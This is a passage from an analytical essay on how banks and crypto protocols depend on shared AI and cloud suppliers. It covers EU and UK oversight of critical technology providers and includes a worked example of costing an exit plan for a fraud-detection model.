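The permission layer is probably the best place for a protocol to start, because the code can be short and the properties simple. For example, a lending protocol could let an AI screener hold a withdrawal for up to 30 minutes, but never move funds, hold the same withdrawal twice or interfere with a loan repayment. A proof could then show that the protocol's code enforces these limits whatever the screener does. An intruder who took over the screener could delay each honest withdrawal by at most 30 minutes. The intruder could still let thieves withdraw funds without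 a hold, so the protocol would also need the screener to be reliable.

The limits would also have to apply to the whole route a transaction takes. A proof about the lending program wouldn't help if the rollup's sequencer refused to pass on a repayment. Borrowers would need another way to submit it, such as through Ethereum itself, and that route would have to stay open to unscreened transactions.

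## Supervising the suppliers that banks share

A mathematical proof can't make a supplier keep its service running. The European Union and Britain have tried to reduce the risk of banks losing a service by supervising some of their suppliers directly. Banks are easier to protect this way than most protocols, because each bank has a legal owner and a regulator that can make it plan for losing a supplier. Both regimes are new, so there is more evidence about what their rules allow than about how well they work.

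### What one bank can't see or fix

A bank knows which vendor checks its payments for fraud, but it usually can't see its competitors' contracts, and it may not know whose AI model its own vendor uses. If it discovered that it shared a model with nine other banks, it could spend £5 million on moving to another, but the other nine would be as exposed as before. It would still suffer if they failed, because its customers send money to theirs.

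British banks are relying more on outside AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

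Those figures don't show how many firms share a supplier, but the 2024 survey came closer to measuring this. According to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the three largest model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms reported, and the three largest cloud providers for 73% of the cloud providers. The supply of models was therefore less concentrated than the supply of cloud computing, at least in 2024.

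A shared fault can also be hard to recognise. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time but its answers get worse, perhaps because the supplier has changed it. British banks must set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate, often as a length of time. A fraud model that stayed online would not breach such a limit, however many thefts it missed. Each bank might blame its extra losses on a bad month, but a supervisor comparing ten banks could see that the losses all began on the same day.

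### Europe's registers and its list of critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, licensed crypto companies and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their information and communication technology, including AI systems that support a financial service.

Each firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and make it available to its supervisor. For important functions, the register also covers the subcontractors the service depends on. If a bank's fraud vendor relies on another company's model, that company should appear in the register if the vendor has disclosed it. Firms also need a tested exit plan for services that support critical or important functions, and the contract must require the supplier to keep working during a transition period.

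The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and financial markets, use the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that they apply four criteria from the act. In plain terms, these are:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that depend on it are
- how far those firms rely on it for critical or important functions
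- how hard it would be to replace

A supplier has six weeks to object to its designation, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* Banks that provide technology to other financial firms are exempt, as are companies that serve only their own group or a single country.

One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion would pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months, which is about half a percent of its annual turnover.

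The fine applies when a supplier fails to provide information, reports or access. It doesn't directly enforce the recommendations, which a supplier can decline if it gives reasons. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. That threat is credible only if the banks have an alternative, so the supervisors' strongest power depends on the banks' exit plans.

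The authorities published their first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025 (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). It includes Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom (PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*), as well as Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

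The list included no stand-alone AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and no specialist security vendor. Cloudflare, which had a big outage the day the list came out, wasn't on it either. But Google and Microsoft develop AI models and sell security products, and the large cloud companies also host other developers' models, so the overseers can reach part of the AI supply chain through these companies. DORA requires an updated list every year, so the second was due around the end of 2026.

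### Britain's nine critical third parties

Britain's regime has a broader legal test. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential financial services depend on the supplier, and the number and types of firms that use it.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
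|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European authorities | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' recommendation |
| Main powers | Information requests, inspections, recommendations | Information requests, investigations, binding rules and directions |
| Strongest sanctions | Daily fines for not cooperating, and orders to banks to stop using the service | Public censure, and limits or bans on serving financial firms |
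| Designations | 19 in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 and five in November 2026 |

Parliament created the powers in 2023, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no suppliers for another 18 months. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

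The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, which supplies investment software, Form3, which runs payment technology, and Bloomberg, Bottomline and Broadridge (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Neither group included a stand-alone AI developer or specialist security vendor.

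The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial safety, jointly oversee the nine. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, this oversight covers only the important services each company provides to the financial sector. If an AI model ran on Google's cloud, the regulators could ask whether the service would survive a data-centre failure, but it's less clear that they would test whether the model had become worse at spotting fraud.

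### The Financial Policy Committee on AI

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, has monitored the reliance on shared suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). In April 2025, according to *The AI Resilience Gap*, the committee also named concentration among the suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk.

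By June 2026 the committee was more worried about attacks. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) says frontier AI might find and exploit software flaws faster than firms could repair them. It adds that a rush of repairs could cause outages across connected services. Something similar happened in Cloudflare's outage of December 2025. The committee wanted to consider what standard of resilience to expect from smaller technology suppliers as well as the largest, and said these developments made it more important to put the critical third parties regime into operation.

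The Bank has also set up an AI Consortium of outside members, whose views aren't official policy. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that the consortium's workshop on concentration surveyed members' professional contacts and found few alternatives, particularly for models and computing power. Earlier minutes list capacity shortages and disruption from model updates among the risks.

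These assessments describe the danger better than they measure it. A more useful measure would be the number of important banking services that would stop or get worse if one named model disappeared. Financial firms expect the problem to grow. In the 2026 survey that Wraight reported, 40% rated critical dependencies on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected them to be one within one to three years.

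### An exit plan for a fraud model

A hypothetical bank handles 2 million payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent, at £1,500 each. An outside model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest payments. If the model becomes unavailable, the bank can fall back on its own older system, which catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.3%.

The fallback lets through £120,000 of fraud a day instead of £60,000. It also raises alerts from about 2,160 a day to 6,120. If an analyst can check 80 alerts a day, the bank needs 77 analysts instead of 27. The extra 50 would cost £12,500 a day at £250 each, and the bank can't hire and train them at short notice. It could flag fewer payments to reduce the work, but then it would miss more fraud.

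Finding a permanent replacement takes much longer than switching to the fallback:

| Step | Time if the bank starts from nothing |
|---|---|
| Sign a contract and review the new vendor's security | 8 weeks |
| Connect the new model to the payment system | 6 weeks |
| Test it on past payments | 2 weeks |
| Run it on live payments without letting it block any | 8 weeks |
| Hand over gradually | 4 weeks |

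The live test is slow because frauds are rare and customers take time to report them. The number of frauds needed to measure a model's catch rate is roughly:

frauds needed = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ margin of error²

To measure a catch rate of about 80% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the bank needs about 1,540 frauds. It would see that many in eight days and might wait another six weeks for customers' reports. A small bank with five frauds a day would need ten months to see as many. It would have to rely more on past payments, which it can do only if it has kept the data. The contract should therefore let the bank keep every input it sent, every score it received and the record of which payments proved fraudulent. If the vendor calculated some of the inputs itself, the bank should ask for those too, because they may otherwise be unavailable to the new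 model.

The 28 weeks would cost this bank about £14 million in extra fraud and staff. A second vendor, already connected and tested every few months, could take over within a day and avoid nearly all of that. If keeping it ready cost £2 million a year, the bank would save money only if the chance of suddenly losing the first model for good was above about 14% a year. Many banks would reasonably put the risk lower and decide against a second vendor. But that calculation leaves out the harm to other banks and to the public, which is the best argument for having a regulator require the plan.

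An exit plan that works for one bank can also fail if ten banks use it at once. Suppose they all choose the same replacement vendor, which can take only three banks at a time through the first two steps. The tenth bank would wait 42 weeks to begin and finish after 70 weeks. A supervisor that could read all ten plans would foresee the delay. It could also check whether the replacement runs on the same underlying model as the original.

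The bank also needs a way to notice if the model gets worse without warning. It could send the model the same few hundred stored payments every night and compare the scores. A sudden change would suggest that the supplier had altered the model, weeks before customers' reports revealed it. The bank would still have to watch its losses, because this test wouldn't detect a new kind of fraud that an unchanged model misses.

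### Whether supervision favours large suppliers

Bank managers may see designation as a mark of quality and feel safer choosing a company that the authorities already watch. Meanwhile, a small AI vendor has to answer every bank's questions about security, contracts and exit plans with far fewer staff than Microsoft has.

The British regulators reply that designation isn't the same as authorisation. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures, and that regulators will periodically review whether each company still meets the test. The regulators' rules also bar a designated company from implying that they endorse it. That addresses misleading advertising, but a cautious manager can still infer endorsement from the designation itself.

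How the regulators recover the cost of oversight could help or hurt smaller suppliers. They are consulting on this until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Charging the designated companies would slightly reduce their advantage, while charging all banks would make those that use smaller suppliers subsidise the supervision of the large suppliers.

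### Orders from another government

DORA lets financial firms keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of its designation. This gives the overseers a local company to deal with. But if the US government ordered an American parent company to cut off foreigners, as it did with Anthropic in June, the subsidiary couldn't supply a model that the parent had switched off.

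The authorities have mostly responded with cooperation and contingency planning. The FCA says the British regulators have signed an agreement to share information about critical suppliers, and the Financial Policy Committee wants closer coordination through the G7 and the international Financial Stability Board. These arrangements might provide a warning, but they don't give the UK or the EU a veto over an American order.

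Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) describes the existing rules as "conceptually sound" and says they need updated assumptions more than a new regime. It also calls for Europe to develop its own capabilities and for firms outside the United States to have access to programmes such as Project Glasswing. The technology trade body techUK, whose report Wraight quotes, argues that British finance doesn't have to own its technology to be sovereign and that control and choice matter more. For the fraud model, that would mean having a tested replacement that the same government couldn't switch off, such as a model running on the bank's own machines.

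### Protocols with nobody to supervise

Both regimes work through regulated financial firms. A licensed crypto exchange in the EU has to keep a register for its supervisor, but a DAO with no legal identity has no supervisor. When regulators decide which suppliers to designate, they also consider the harm to the financial system and the firms in it. A vendor that screened transactions for forty rollups but had no regulated customers would probably not be designated, even if its failure could freeze billions of dollars.

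The FCA has started to address part of this. According to CMS, the FCA is consulting on guidance about how existing rules on operational resilience and financial crime affect firms in decentralised finance. The guidance could cover a company that runs a rollup or a protocol's website, but would be harder to apply to a program that no company controls.

A protocol could still adopt the useful parts voluntarily. Its voters could require contractors to disclose their models and subcontractors, and could pay for a yearly rehearsal of losing a supplier. Aave replaced its risk manager within weeks largely because it already had a second one under contract. A protocol's register could also be public, unlike a bank's. Ten rollups could then discover for themselves that they all depended on one model, but a thief could read the same registers and learn that one attack might work on all ten.
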